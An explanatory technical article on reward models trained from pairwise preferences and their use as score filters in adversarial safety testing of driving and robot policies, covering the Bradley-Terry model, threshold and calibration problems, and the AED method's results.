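# Reward models learned from pairwise preferences, and their use as filters in safety testing

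## From pairwise judgments to a score and a filter

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a numerical score to a piece of behaviour, such as a simulated drive, a robot's movement or a chatbot's reply. Many reward models learn from pairwise preferences, which are judgments that one example shows more of some property than another. Developers mostly use the scores to train other systems, especially language models, but safety testers can also use such scores to decide which test results should count.

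Suppose an engineer tests a driving program for dangerous mistakes in a simulator, where a second program, designed to cause a crash, controls the surrounding cars. One of these cars swerves across the lane line into the side of the tested car, which was keeping its lane and had no time to react. The simulator correctly logs a collision, but the collision is no evidence of a fault in the tested car. A test that counts it mixes the tested car's mistakes with crashes that no driver could have avoided. The engineer can set such crashes aside using a reward model that scores each crash by how far the tested car was to blame, provided that someone also chooses the minimum score for a crash to count.

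### Why compare instead of writing a rule

The vocabulary here comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step the program receives an observation (the positions and speeds of nearby cars, say) and takes an action (brake, steer left). Its policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. One complete run is an episode, and a short piece of a run is a segment; many papers use "trajectory" for either. After each step the program also receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode.

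In the road test, the tested policy stays fixed while an adversary policy, which drives the other cars, learns from rewards. If every collision earns a point, ramming is the quickest way to collect points. The engineer wants to reward only effective failures, which are crashes for which the tested car is responsible, and so needs a formula for responsibility.

Such a formula is hard to write. A rule that excuses the tested car whenever another car changed lanes in the two seconds before impact also excuses a tested car that had a clear view and enough room to brake but did nothing. Adding a clause about braking distance fixes that case, but the rule then fails on another. *AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a method for finding faults in driving policies, had a language model write the reward function. The chosen function limited how sharply the other cars could steer and accelerate, and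 checked whether the tested car had caused the collision. In the paper's worked case, 62.33 percent of the episodes that the resulting adversary produced were still accidents for which the tested car was not responsible.

A person who watches two crashes can often tell which was more the tested car's fault without being able to state the rule. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought this kind of learning to modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. Zhao (2026) makes the same point about chatbots in *From Approximation to Emergence*. A rater may have no idea whether a reply deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still pick the better of two with confidence. Neither source covers blame for crashes, where two observers may well disagree even about which crash was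 more the car's fault.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

To get from comparisons to scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce judgments. The usual choice is much older than reward models. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to a 1928 work on chess by Zermelo; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952 and gave it their names. Each item has a positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of their combined strength. If we write each strength as e raised to a score s, which can be any number, positive or negative, and divide top and bottom by A's strength, we get

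$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the difference grows. In the same way, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

An episode has many steps, and the score has to cover all of them. Christiano and colleagues let the network give a reward to every step and took the sum:

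$$s_A = \sum_t \hat r(o_t, a_t)$$

Here o and a are the observation and action at step t, and the hat marks an estimate. A judge who says only which of two clips was better still provides information about every step in both. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a different practice for language models, where the network usually takes the prompt and the whole reply as input and produces one number at the end.

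Training looks for the network whose probabilities fit the recorded judgments best. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big[\mu \log P(A \succ B) + (1-\mu)\log P(B \succ A)\big]$$

where μ is 1 if the judge preferred A and 0 if the judge preferred B. For a single pair this is just minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual answer.

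If crash A has a score of 2.0 and crash B a score of 0.5, the logistic function converts the gap of 1.5 into a probability of 0.82 that the judge finds the tested car more to blame in A. The loss is 0.20 if the judge picks A and 1.70 if the judge picks B. Training then adjusts the scores, and the size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap equals the probability the model had assigned to the answer the judge did not choose. That probability is 0.18 if the judge picks A and 0.82 if the judge picks B, so the gradient is more than four times as large for the less expected label.

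A single careless label on a pair with a very large score gap therefore produces a very large loss. Christiano and colleagues limited this effect by assuming that the human answers at random 10 percent of the time. Every answer then has a probability of at least 0.05, so one mistake can add no more than about 3.0 to the loss. They also let judges call two clips equally good, in which case μ is one half and the loss is lowest when the scores are equal. This is a workaround, because the model itself has no third outcome for a tie. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the model's limitations.

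Another item on that list is transitivity, and the model requires a strong form of it. Hamilton and colleagues show that the odds must multiply. If judges prefer A to B by four to one, and B to C by four to one, they must prefer A to C by sixteen to one, or 94 percent of the time. Real judgments of blame need not follow this rule, because a judge may decide one pair on speed and another on lane position, while a single score has to combine both.

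In a sports league, the same teams meet repeatedly, so each team's score rests on many comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that scoring N separate items from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, whereas a given chatbot reply typically appears in only one. Reward models can work with so few because the network computes each score from the item's content instead of keeping a separate score for each item. A judgment about one swerve therefore affects the scores of similar swerves. The score for a crash unlike any in the training pairs is an extrapolation.

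### Comparisons fix an order and leave the threshold open

Subtracting 1 from both scores in the example gives crash A 1.0 and crash B −0.5. The gap is still 1.5 and the probability is still 0.82. The loss on every comparison is also unchanged, so comparison data cannot determine which version to use. But a filter that accepts every crash with a score above zero would accept both crashes before the subtraction and reject B afterwards.

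This freedom is harmless for training a chatbot or ranking chess players. But a filter that must accept or reject each crash needs a threshold, a score above which it accepts, and comparisons do not provide one. They can show that the tested car was more to blame in crash A than in crash B, but not whether it was to blame in either.

Practitioners fix the position of the scores by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores to sum to zero, because the model has no unique solution without such a constraint. Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to an average of zero, noting that the position of the rewards is "underdetermined". Zero then means the average for the collection, which makes it a poor threshold, since some scenarios will score above zero even in a batch made up entirely of ambushes.

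Comparisons can leave more than a single constant undetermined. Judges of chatbots usually compare two replies to the same prompt, and Zhao proves that one can then add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any probability. A score of 0.5 on one prompt therefore need not mean the same as 0.5 on another. The same applies to driving if judges only compare crashes on the same stretch of road. A single threshold for motorways and roundabouts would then rely on a comparison that nobody made.

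Summing over steps can also make the ranking depend on an arbitrary constant. Suppose crash A's score of 2.0 came from 20 steps at 0.1 each, and crash B's 0.5 from 5 steps at 0.1 each. Subtracting 0.2 from every step gives A −2.0 and B −0.5, which reverses their order. A constant per step cancels out only between episodes of equal length, so a model trained on clips of equal length can have any constant. That constant affects the ranking when the model scores whole episodes of different lengths, such as simulated drives that end at a crash.

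Training on such a score has the same weakness. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) notes that where episodes truly end, shifting the reward changes which policy is best, because a bonus per step favours long episodes and a penalty per step favours short ones. Christiano and colleagues removed all variable-length episodes from their experiments because when an episode ends gives away information about the task, and this also avoided the problem of shifted rewards.

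Setting a threshold requires judgments about individual items. The most direct way to get them is to replace comparisons with yes-or-no labels. Developers do this with what Lambert calls outcome reward models, which estimate the probability that a solution is correct. The drawback is that comparisons are easier to make. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) keeps the choice between replies and adds an option to reject them all. That option scores zero by definition, so a positive score means "better than nothing", though how good a reply must be to score above zero still varies with the prompt. Safe RLHF, a training method for chatbots, adds a separate judgment of whether each reply is harmful.

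### Three uses of the score as a filter

A tester can apply the score after the test. The adversary runs, the simulator records the crashes, and the tester filters out those that score below the threshold. This use depends wholly on the threshold, but the rejected crashes remain on record, so anyone who doubts the filter can inspect a sample of them.

The score can also be used to train the adversary. Qiu and colleagues combine the learned score with the original reward function and penalise the adversary when the score marks an episode as the wrong kind of accident, so that it learns to look for the right kind. This saves simulation time on useless crashes, but it also makes errors harder to find. If some kind of real fault wrongly gets a low score, the adversary learns to avoid producing it, which leaves no discarded episodes where a reviewer could find the mistake. Training also makes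 overrated episodes more common, because the adversary has an incentive to seek them out.

The remaining option, best-of-N sampling, is to generate several candidates and keep the one with the highest score. It needs no threshold, because adding a constant to every score does not change which candidate ranks highest. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-N. The paper also proves that such a model can do worse than a less accurate one when it supplies the reward in training, so good performance in one use does not guarantee good performance in the other. Best-of-N always returns a candidate, even if all of them are ambushes, so a tester who wants to count faults still needs a threshold.

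A filter can make two kinds of error. A false accept is an item it keeps that lacks the property, such as the swerving car from the beginning, counted as a fault of the tested car. A false reject is an item it discards that has the property, which in a safety test means that a real fault goes uncounted. False accepts make the tested system look worse than it is and lead engineers to look for faults that do not exist. This is a nuisance, but the engineers will usually notice the error once they watch the recordings. False rejects make the system look safer than it is, and they are likely to go unnoticed because nobody watches the recordings that the filter has discarded.

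How much this matters depends on what the developer claims. If the claim is that the car caused no crash in 10,000 simulated drives, the error to worry about is a false reject, which could hide a crash the car caused. If the developer reports a failure rate, both kinds of error can distort it, but they can also cancel out. A filter that discards ten real faults and keeps ten ambushes still gives the right total. Raising the threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. For a safety claim, it seems better to set the threshold low and have people check the crashes that get through, as long as there are few enough to check.

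### Two different faults called miscalibration

Calling a reward model miscalibrated can mean that its probabilities are wrong or that the filter's threshold is wrong. The first is the statistical sense, in which stated probabilities should match observed frequencies. Among pairs where the model gives one response an 80 percent chance of being preferred, that response should be preferred 80 percent of the time. In the second sense, the filter lets through too much or too little because the threshold is too low or too high. Either fault can occur without the other, as the running example shows if we suppose that the original scores gave correct probabilities and that zero was the correct threshold for them.

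| Change to the scores | Crash A | Crash B | Probability that the judge picks A | Accepted above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.82 | both |
| Subtract 1 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.82 | A only |
| Double | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 | both |

Subtracting 1 from the scores breaks the filter, although the probabilities remain perfect. Doubling the scores makes the model overconfident without affecting the filter. The crashes are in the same order in all three rows, so the held-out accuracy (the share of comparisons not used in training that the model orders correctly) is also the same. Neither fault therefore shows up in the figure developers most often quote for a reward model.

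The way labels are made can cause overconfident probabilities. Hamilton and colleagues give a condition for the best-fitting scores to be finite: however the items are split into two groups, each group must have won at least once against the other. Qiu and colleagues built their pairs by rule, always preferring an effective accident of the intended type to an ineffective one or one of another type, so the losing group never wins and the condition fails. A network that can tell the groups apart will then keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between their scores until training stops. The size of the gap therefore depends more on when training stopped than on anyone's uncertainty, though the ranking may still be excellent.

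The two faults also call for different checks. To find wrong probabilities, one can collect more comparisons and count how often the 80-percent pairs turn out as predicted; rescaling the scores will often correct them. No number of comparisons will reveal a misplaced threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) states that a single Bradley-Terry score is not a probability that the item is acceptable, and that uses such as safety gating need an additional calibration step to turn it into one. For the road test, that step means asking people whether the tested car was at fault in individual crashes, especially those with scores near the proposed threshold.

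## Robots and Atari games: a reward learned from short clips

Christiano and colleagues tested learning from comparisons on simulated robots and Atari games. They used the learned score to train policies, not to filter. Most of their tasks came with a true reward, which is the formula or game score that the simulator computes. They hid it from the learner and used it afterwards to measure how well each policy had done. A blame score is harder to check, because even a simulator that logs every collision has no built-in measure of fault.

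### The training loop

Training starts with a policy that acts at random. The system records the policy's behaviour and shows a person two video clips of it, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". The system then fits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, using the Bradley-Terry loss. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total predicted reward, which changes the policy's behaviour and produces new kinds of clips to compare. These steps run in parallel, so the policy keeps training while the person compares clips.

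Comparisons were most frequent at the start of training. In the robot tasks, a quarter of them covered clips from the untrained policy, and the rate fell as training continued. In the Atari games, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that old clips of very poor play did not outweigh recent ones.

Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm made most of the comparisons. They spent three to five seconds on each pair of clips, and between 30 minutes and five hours on a whole experiment. They judged less than 1 percent of what the policy did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

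The instructions told contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". For the Atari games, they added that it did not matter how the player had got into its situation. This suits a reward that the model adds up step by step, since it scores each moment separately. It would be a poor instruction for judging blame, because if the tested car pulled out in front of a lorry four seconds before the impact, a two-second clip of the crash would not show the mistake.

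### Three reward models and a choice of questions

Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. For each model, they held back a share of the comparisons to check that it was not merely memorising answers. They then rescaled the three outputs to a common range and averaged them to get the final reward.

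The ensemble also helped choose which pairs to show people. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each network predict the person's answer, and kept the pairs whose predictions varied most. It would choose a pair with predicted probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 over one with 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95. It would also choose that pair over one with 0.5 from all three networks, because those predictions are uncertain but don't vary.

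Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation to asking the most useful question, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. But in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) found that choosing pairs by the reward model's uncertainty beat random choice on a simulated four-legged robot, even though more of the chosen pairs were ties. Anyone who selects questions this way should measure held-out accuracy on a separate random sample, because the selected pairs are unusual by design and accuracy on them is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary crashes.

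The 10 percent allowance for random answers is based on the assumption that people make careless mistakes as often on obvious pairs as on difficult ones.

The system kept ties in the training data but dropped pairs that the contractor marked "can't tell". In a task where the robot had to keep a pendulum upright, two fallen pendulums counted as a tie, and the contractor could answer "can't tell" if a pendulum was off the edge of the screen. Dropping the "can't tell" pairs keeps guesses out of the training data. In a crash filter, it would also leave the reward model without examples of the crashes that people find hardest to judge, which the filter would still have to score.

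### Results against the true reward

The eight robot tasks included hopping, walking, swimming and balancing a pendulum. With 700 human comparisons per task, the policies performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also ran the method with a synthetic judge, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Policies trained on 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, human comparisons were anywhere from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. The evidence for human comparisons is weaker, because each human result comes from a single run and each synthetic result is an average of five. One of the paper's authors also made the comparisons for two of the eight tasks.

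The seven Atari games were harder. People made 5,500 comparisons per game, and the researchers blacked out the on-screen score so that the reward model could not use it. With 3,300 synthetic answers, policies for *BeamRider* and *Pong* did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. Policies for *Seaquest* and *Qbert* approached that level more slowly, and those for *SpaceInvaders* and *Breakout* improved a great deal but never reached it. Human answers often did about as well as a set of synthetic answers 40 percent smaller. On *Qbert*, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

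Human labels gave better results than synthetic ones on a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer an upright robot. In the racing game *Enduro*, contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, which the game's own score does not, and the resulting policy did better than one trained on that score by a comparable algorithm. In both tasks, people helped by departing from the true reward. The same tendency could do harm in a crash filter, because judges who give the tested car some blame for merely driving close to another car are no longer measuring responsibility for the crash.

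Christiano and colleagues then tried behaviours for which no reward function existed. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in *Enduro* learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. These tasks are closer to that of a tester who wants to score blame. The experiments show that the method can learn a new property, but they don't provide an error rate, because the researchers supplied the comparisons themselves and judged success by watching the results.

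### What happened without new comparisons

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time. In one ablation, they collected every comparison at the beginning and did not update the reward model as the policy changed. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and the policy was trained to maximize that part.

In *Pong*, a table tennis game, this sometimes produced a policy that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. This was probably because the policy lost many points and won few early in training, so the early clips taught the reward model much more about losing than about winning. By the time the policy was good enough to win, people had stopped comparing clips of its play.

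The same thing could happen to an adversary that learns from a blame score. Suppose people compare crashes from an untrained adversary, which mostly rams the tested car, and the developer then stops updating the reward model. As the adversary improves, it may cause kinds of crashes that nobody has compared and drift towards those the model overrates. Scoring recorded crashes with a fixed model is less risky because the adversary never trained on the scores, but those crashes may still differ from the ones people compared.

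Clip length also made a large difference. Christiano and colleagues found that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to match their earlier results in the robot tasks with single frames instead of clips.

### Simulated teachers who make mistakes

Because it is difficult to tell which of a real person's answers are wrong, Lee and colleagues used simulated teachers, which compare the true rewards of two clips and then depart from the correct answer in a controlled way. They tested two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, and measured success relative to training on the true reward. They used two learning methods, PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano's method. PEBBLE first has the robot try out varied movements, and it recalculates the rewards of all past experience whenever the reward model changes.

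| Teacher | Difference from a perfect teacher | Effect described by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Reverses 10 percent of its answers | Often poor performance |
| Stochastic | Answers at random, with Bradley-Terry probabilities | Often poor performance |
| Skip | Discards pairs in which both clips have a low reward | Fairly efficient learning; better than the perfect teacher on the four-legged robot |
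| Equal | Calls a tie when the rewards are close | Fairly efficient learning; better than the perfect teacher on the four-legged robot |
| Myopic | Gives later steps more weight | No conclusion stated |

Wrong answers did more damage than missing ones. The stochastic teacher answers exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, but its answers are still noisy, so the network needs more comparisons to average out the noise. Lee and colleagues also tried softened labels, with 0.95 and 0.05 in place of 1 and 0, against the teacher that reversed 10 percent of its answers, but the gain was marginal.

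The paper does not explain why ties and skipped pairs helped on the four-legged robot. Forcing a choice between two nearly identical clips may train the network to score them differently for no good reason. For crashes, this is a reason to let judges say that two drivers were equally to blame.

The myopic teacher is the most relevant to judging blame. It prefers the clip with the larger weighted sum

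$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

where H is the number of steps in the clip, r is the true reward at step t, and γ is 0.9. Each step thus counts for 10 percent less than the one after it. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry about 65 percent of the total weight. A person who watches a crash and mainly remembers the impact makes the same kind of error, and may miss the lane change that caused it. Collecting more answers would not help if most judges share the habit, because their errors all point the same way.

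### Vision models as labellers

Simulated teachers need a true reward, so they cannot label a property that nobody has programmed. Several recent projects instead use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. A developer can describe the goal in a sentence and ask the model which of two images is closer to it.

Vision models vary widely in how often they answer correctly. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on robot and *Minecraft* tasks, with up to 100 labelled pairs per task. The most consistent, Gemini-2.0-Flash, agreed with the reference labels on 70 to 91 percent of pairs. Several others scored exactly 50 percent on many tasks, which is what a model gets if it gives the same answer every time. CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image matches a text, agreed on only 7 percent of pairs in a drawer-opening task,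 which means it ranked almost every pair backwards. Allowing for random error would not correct this, but a person who checked 20 of its answers would notice the problem.

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. On nine of the ten tasks, Gemini-2.0-Flash made more mistakes than Lee's teacher, which was wrong 10 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the teacher made mistakes on easy and hard pairs alike, while a vision model may err mostly on close calls that matter less.

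Another approach is to have people label a few pairs and let an algorithm extend those labels to the rest. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports how well the extended labels agree with the true reward on seven robot tasks. Excluding pairs with equal true rewards, agreement was 67.0 percent on one task and above 90 percent on the other six, with a high of 98.8 percent.

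A more recent model does not guarantee good policies either. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna to label images of a simulated robot arm. They compared three labelling methods: simple pairwise questions, a two-stage version in which the model first writes an analysis of the pair, and rankings of several images at once. The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which the trained arm succeeded, averaged over five runs.

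| Source of the reward | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 86 | 100 | 88 |
| Pairwise labels | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| Pairwise labels after a written analysis | 92 | 39 | 28 |
| Rankings of four images | 86 | 48 | 41 |

On the drawer task, the vision model's labels worked as well as the true reward. On the other two tasks, success fell by about half or more, although the questions were of the same kind. The cause may be wrong labels, but it may also be the small number of questions (728 in the simple pairwise case). Results also varied widely between runs. Katkuri and colleagues had picked tasks that are easy to judge from a picture and made the robot transparent so that it would not block the view. Crash recordings usually lack these advantages.

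These labellers also get less information than Christiano's contractors did. Katkuri and colleagues compared single images, as did Chen and colleagues, who considered the models' reasoning about video less reliable in complex scenes. A single image can show how far a drawer is open but not whether a driver had time to brake, so high agreement on drawers is weak evidence that a vision model could label blame.

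Chen and colleagues also found a limit of the single score. In RingWorld, a test world, the agent must keep moving clockwise around a closed loop. Each position is ahead of the previous one, but scores assigned to positions can't keep rising all the way around a loop, and a policy trained on such scores failed. They added a second network that compares the current image with an earlier one and gives a reward of 1 for progress or −1 for regress, but only if it is confident with the images in either order. This solved RingWorld but is of little use to a filter, which needs a score for each crash on its own to accept or reject it.

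If the labels are unreliable, a developer can limit what they are able to affect. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, kept a true reward for completing the task and used a small vision model's labels only to speed up learning. They turned the learned score into a potential Φ, a rating of how promising each state is, and paid the policy a bonus for moving from state s to state s′:

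$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. In the sum of discounted bonuses over an episode, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. If the final potential is set to zero, only −Φ of the starting state remains. The policy doesn't affect where it starts, so the bonus changes every policy's total by the same amount. Bad labels can still slow learning, but in theory they cannot change which policy is best.

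That guarantee also makes the method unsuitable for filtering crashes. If the adversary's true reward is one point per collision, using a blame score as a potential may help it find collisions faster, but it will still earn as much as before for ramming the tested car. To make the adversary prefer crashes that the tested car caused, the blame score has to change the goal, so any errors in the score will affect the goal too.

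### Comparisons that describe the failure to look for

An attacker can also use pairwise preferences to specify which failure to cause. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, a paper for the 2025 AAAI conference, tested whether an attacker can push a trained robot policy into a specific unwanted behaviour, such as closing a window it had learned to open. Earlier attacks mostly tried to lower the robot's reward, which does not necessarily cause a particular kind of danger. RAT instead learns the target behaviour from pairwise preferences and trains an adversary to steer the robot towards it by slightly altering the robot's observations. In tests on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, each with two kinds of target, the attack succeeded in 72.5 to 99 percent of episodes, while random disturbances succeeded in at most 5.5 percent. An older attack with access to the true reward for the target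 behaviour did better in two of the sixteen cases. Bai and colleagues judged success by where the objects ended up, not by the learned score, so an inflated score could not count as success. The method is meant for human preferences, but in these tests a program that always answered correctly supplied the comparisons, between 1,000 and 9,000 per task. The tests therefore do not show how well the attack would work if the data contained people's mistakes.

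## Driving accidents: selecting those the tested car caused

AED, the method for finding faults in driving policies, uses a reward model to steer its adversary cars away from crashes that the tested car did not cause.

Such crashes are also common on real roads. *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, a case study on automated driving, cites earlier studies in which other vehicles' manoeuvres caused more than 80 percent of the accidents involving automated driving systems in California. The paper uses this figure to justify testing how a car copes with the driver in front of it. A tester who counts only effective failures would exclude most of those accidents. Whether to include them depends on what the test is meant to measure, since a car can make no mistakes of its own and still handle other drivers' mistakes badly. Some crashes are harder to classify. A car that gets cut off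 may have had time to brake, and the tester has to decide whether to count the crash.

### From a written reward to a learned one

AED first gives a language model a description of the traffic environment, the type of accident to look for and the criteria for holding the tested car responsible. In Qiu and colleagues' worked example, the target was a crash in which the tested car changes lanes to the left and hits another vehicle. The language model wrote six candidate reward functions as executable code, and the researchers trained an adversary on each. A person then watched videos of the resulting accidents and picked the function whose adversary had produced the largest share of effective left-lane-change crashes.

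The paper's conclusion describes this as designing rewards "without the need of human experts". That is a slight overstatement, because people still choose among the six candidates and write the criteria for fault.

AED does this for several types of accident in parallel, with a separate reward function and adversary for each. It uses GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to propose the types, and the experiments used three: left-lane-change, right-lane-change and rear-end crashes. An adversary with a single general reward tends to exploit one weakness repeatedly, so separate rewards should reveal a wider range of faults.

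The reward model comes last. Qiu and colleagues wanted one because the chosen function still produced many ineffective accidents. In the worked case, the function already checked for fault and for a left lane change, but only 36.67 percent of the resulting episodes were effective left-lane-change crashes. Another 1.00 percent were rear-end collisions, and the rest were ineffective accidents.

This may have happened because the coded test for fault was too loose, so the adversary earned reward for crashes that should not count. Or the test may have been fine, but the adversary found too few crashes that passed it to learn from. In the first case the reward model corrects a badly specified goal, while in the second it helps the adversary find crashes that meet a goal that was already right. The results do not show which explanation is correct, though the answer affects what can be claimed for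 the method.

### Pairs without a judge

To train the reward model, Qiu and colleagues put effective crashes of the intended type into one dataset and all other recorded episodes into others. A program then draws one episode from the first dataset and one from the others, and records the first as preferred, without a person comparing the two episodes.

This produces labels with very little work. The shares in the worked case correspond exactly to 110, 3 and 187 episodes out of 300. If the batch did contain 300 episodes, there were 110 × 190 = 20,900 possible pairs. But these pairs contain no more information about fault than the 300 sorting decisions they came from. If the criteria put one crash in the wrong dataset, every pair that includes that crash repeats the mistake, and there could be as many as 190 of them.

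The pairs also never match two episodes from the same group. An ambush that no driver could have escaped and a crash for which the tested car was almost responsible both rank below the same effective crashes, but they are never compared with each other, so any order the network gives them is extrapolation. The contractors who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues could express such differences of degree, which are lost when episodes are only sorted into two groups.

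The score also depends on the type of crash, not only on blame. When the target is a left lane change, a rear-end crash that was entirely the tested car's fault loses the comparison, so the reward model learns to score it low. As a filter for all faults, the model would therefore produce false rejects by design. AED avoids this for the three listed types by giving each its own adversary and reward model. But if the tested car had a fault of a fourth type, such as failing to move off when it should, all three reward models would learn to score the resulting crash low, and no adversary would target it. The faults AED can find therefore depend on the list of types, which was written by a language model.

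### The score as a penalty

During the adversary's training, the learned score acts as a penalty added to the language model's reward. For example, an adversary that rams the tested car may still earn reward for getting close to it, but it loses part of that reward when the reward model detects the ramming.

How much the adversary loses by ramming depends on the size of the learned score relative to the written reward. If the penalty is too weak, the adversary still gains by ramming. If it is too strong, the adversary may do best by avoiding crashes or by producing whatever the reward model overrates. Comparisons give little help in choosing the size, particularly because the gaps between scores can keep growing for as long as training continues if the labels never disagree.

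One way round this is to choose the penalty after training. SAGE, the method in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), also generates dangerous traffic scenarios from preferences, but it balances danger against realism rather than selecting for fault. It trains two policies on opposite preferences. The tester can then mix their network weights in any proportion to get intermediate policies without further training. SAGE also keeps hard feasibility limits separate from preferences that can be traded off. A version for blame might let a tester see how the set of crashes changes as the penalty grows before choosing a value.

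### The experiment

Qiu and colleagues tested AED in two simulated environments, Highway and Roundabout, against three driving policies. Value iteration (VI) plans by calculating which actions lead to the best expected outcome. RVI, a robust version, allows for errors in its model of the traffic. D3QN is a neural network that learned to drive by trial and error. Each policy faced two or three adversary cars, which trained for 10 million steps with each of three random seeds.

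Two environments, three policies and two numbers of adversaries make twelve settings, and with three types of accident there are 36 results for each method. Each result is an effective vulnerability rate, the percentage of simulated episodes in which the adversary causes an effective failure of the intended type. The rate measures how reliably an adversary can provoke a fault, not how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic.

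The two baselines were Parallel Eureka and VDARS. Parallel Eureka is AED without the reward model, so the adversary trains only on the reward function the language model wrote. The name comes from Eureka, an earlier method by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) in which a language model writes reward code. VDARS, by Mu, Liu and colleagues (2024), uses one hand-designed reward function to look for accidents in which the tested car is responsible. The table gives selected results in percent.

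| Environment and crash type | Tested policy | Adversaries | VDARS | AED without the reward model | Full AED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, left lane change | D3QN | 3 | 58.24 | 32.22 | 88.89 |
| Highway, left lane change | RVI | 2 | 61.88 | 100 | 100 |
| Highway, right lane change | D3QN | 2 | 0.00 | 90.56 | 100 |
| Highway, right lane change | D3QN | 3 | 0.00 | 11.11 | 12.22 |
| Highway, right lane change | VI | 3 | 26.92 | 92.78 | 90.00 |
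| Highway, rear-end | RVI | 3 | 0.85 | 47.22 | 82.22 |
| Roundabout, rear-end | D3QN | 2 | 5.26 | 15.56 | 21.67 |
| Roundabout, rear-end | RVI | 2 | 13.90 | 2.78 | 3.33 |
| Roundabout, left lane change | D3QN | 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

### How much the reward model added

In the first row, the paper's best case, adding the reward model raised the rate from 32.22 to 88.89 percent. The worked example uses the same setting, but its rate before the reward model was 36.67 percent, presumably because it comes from a different batch of episodes. Without the reward model, the language model's function did worse in this setting than the hand-designed one.

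Most of the gains were much smaller. Across the 36 results, full AED did better than the version without the reward model in 29, equally well in 3 and worse in 4. The median gain was about 3 percentage points. The average gain was about 11 points on the highway and 3 on the roundabout, where rates were already low.

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. Nearly every rate for the two versions of AED is a multiple of 1/180, which suggests that each summarises 180 episodes, perhaps 60 per seed. If so, the rise from 11.11 to 12.22 percent is from 20 crashes to 22, and the fall from 92.78 to 90.00 percent is from 167 to 162. Chance could easily produce either change, but it is unlikely to explain the increase in the first row from 58 crashes to 160.

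Even that jump rests on three training runs per version, and reinforcement learning results often vary a great deal between seeds. The published table prints a small number beside each rate, apparently a measure of spread, but it is hard to interpret. For example, it gives 0.39 beside a rate of 90.56 percent. If 0.39 is a fraction, meaning 39 percentage points, it cannot be the standard deviation across three seeds, because three rates with that average can have a standard deviation of at most about 16 points. If it means 0.39 percentage points, the three runs had almost identical rates. It is therefore difficult to say how much luck in training contributed to the large gains.

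Overall, the reward model seems to have helped, and it helped most where the written reward was partly working. Qiu and colleagues also report especially large gains where the original rewards were "only partially effective". This is consistent with an adversary that already causes some effective crashes and needs to cause more. Where effective crashes are very rare, the reward model has few positive examples to learn from. At a rate of 2.78 percent, a batch of 180 episodes would contain about five.

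### Against the hand-designed reward

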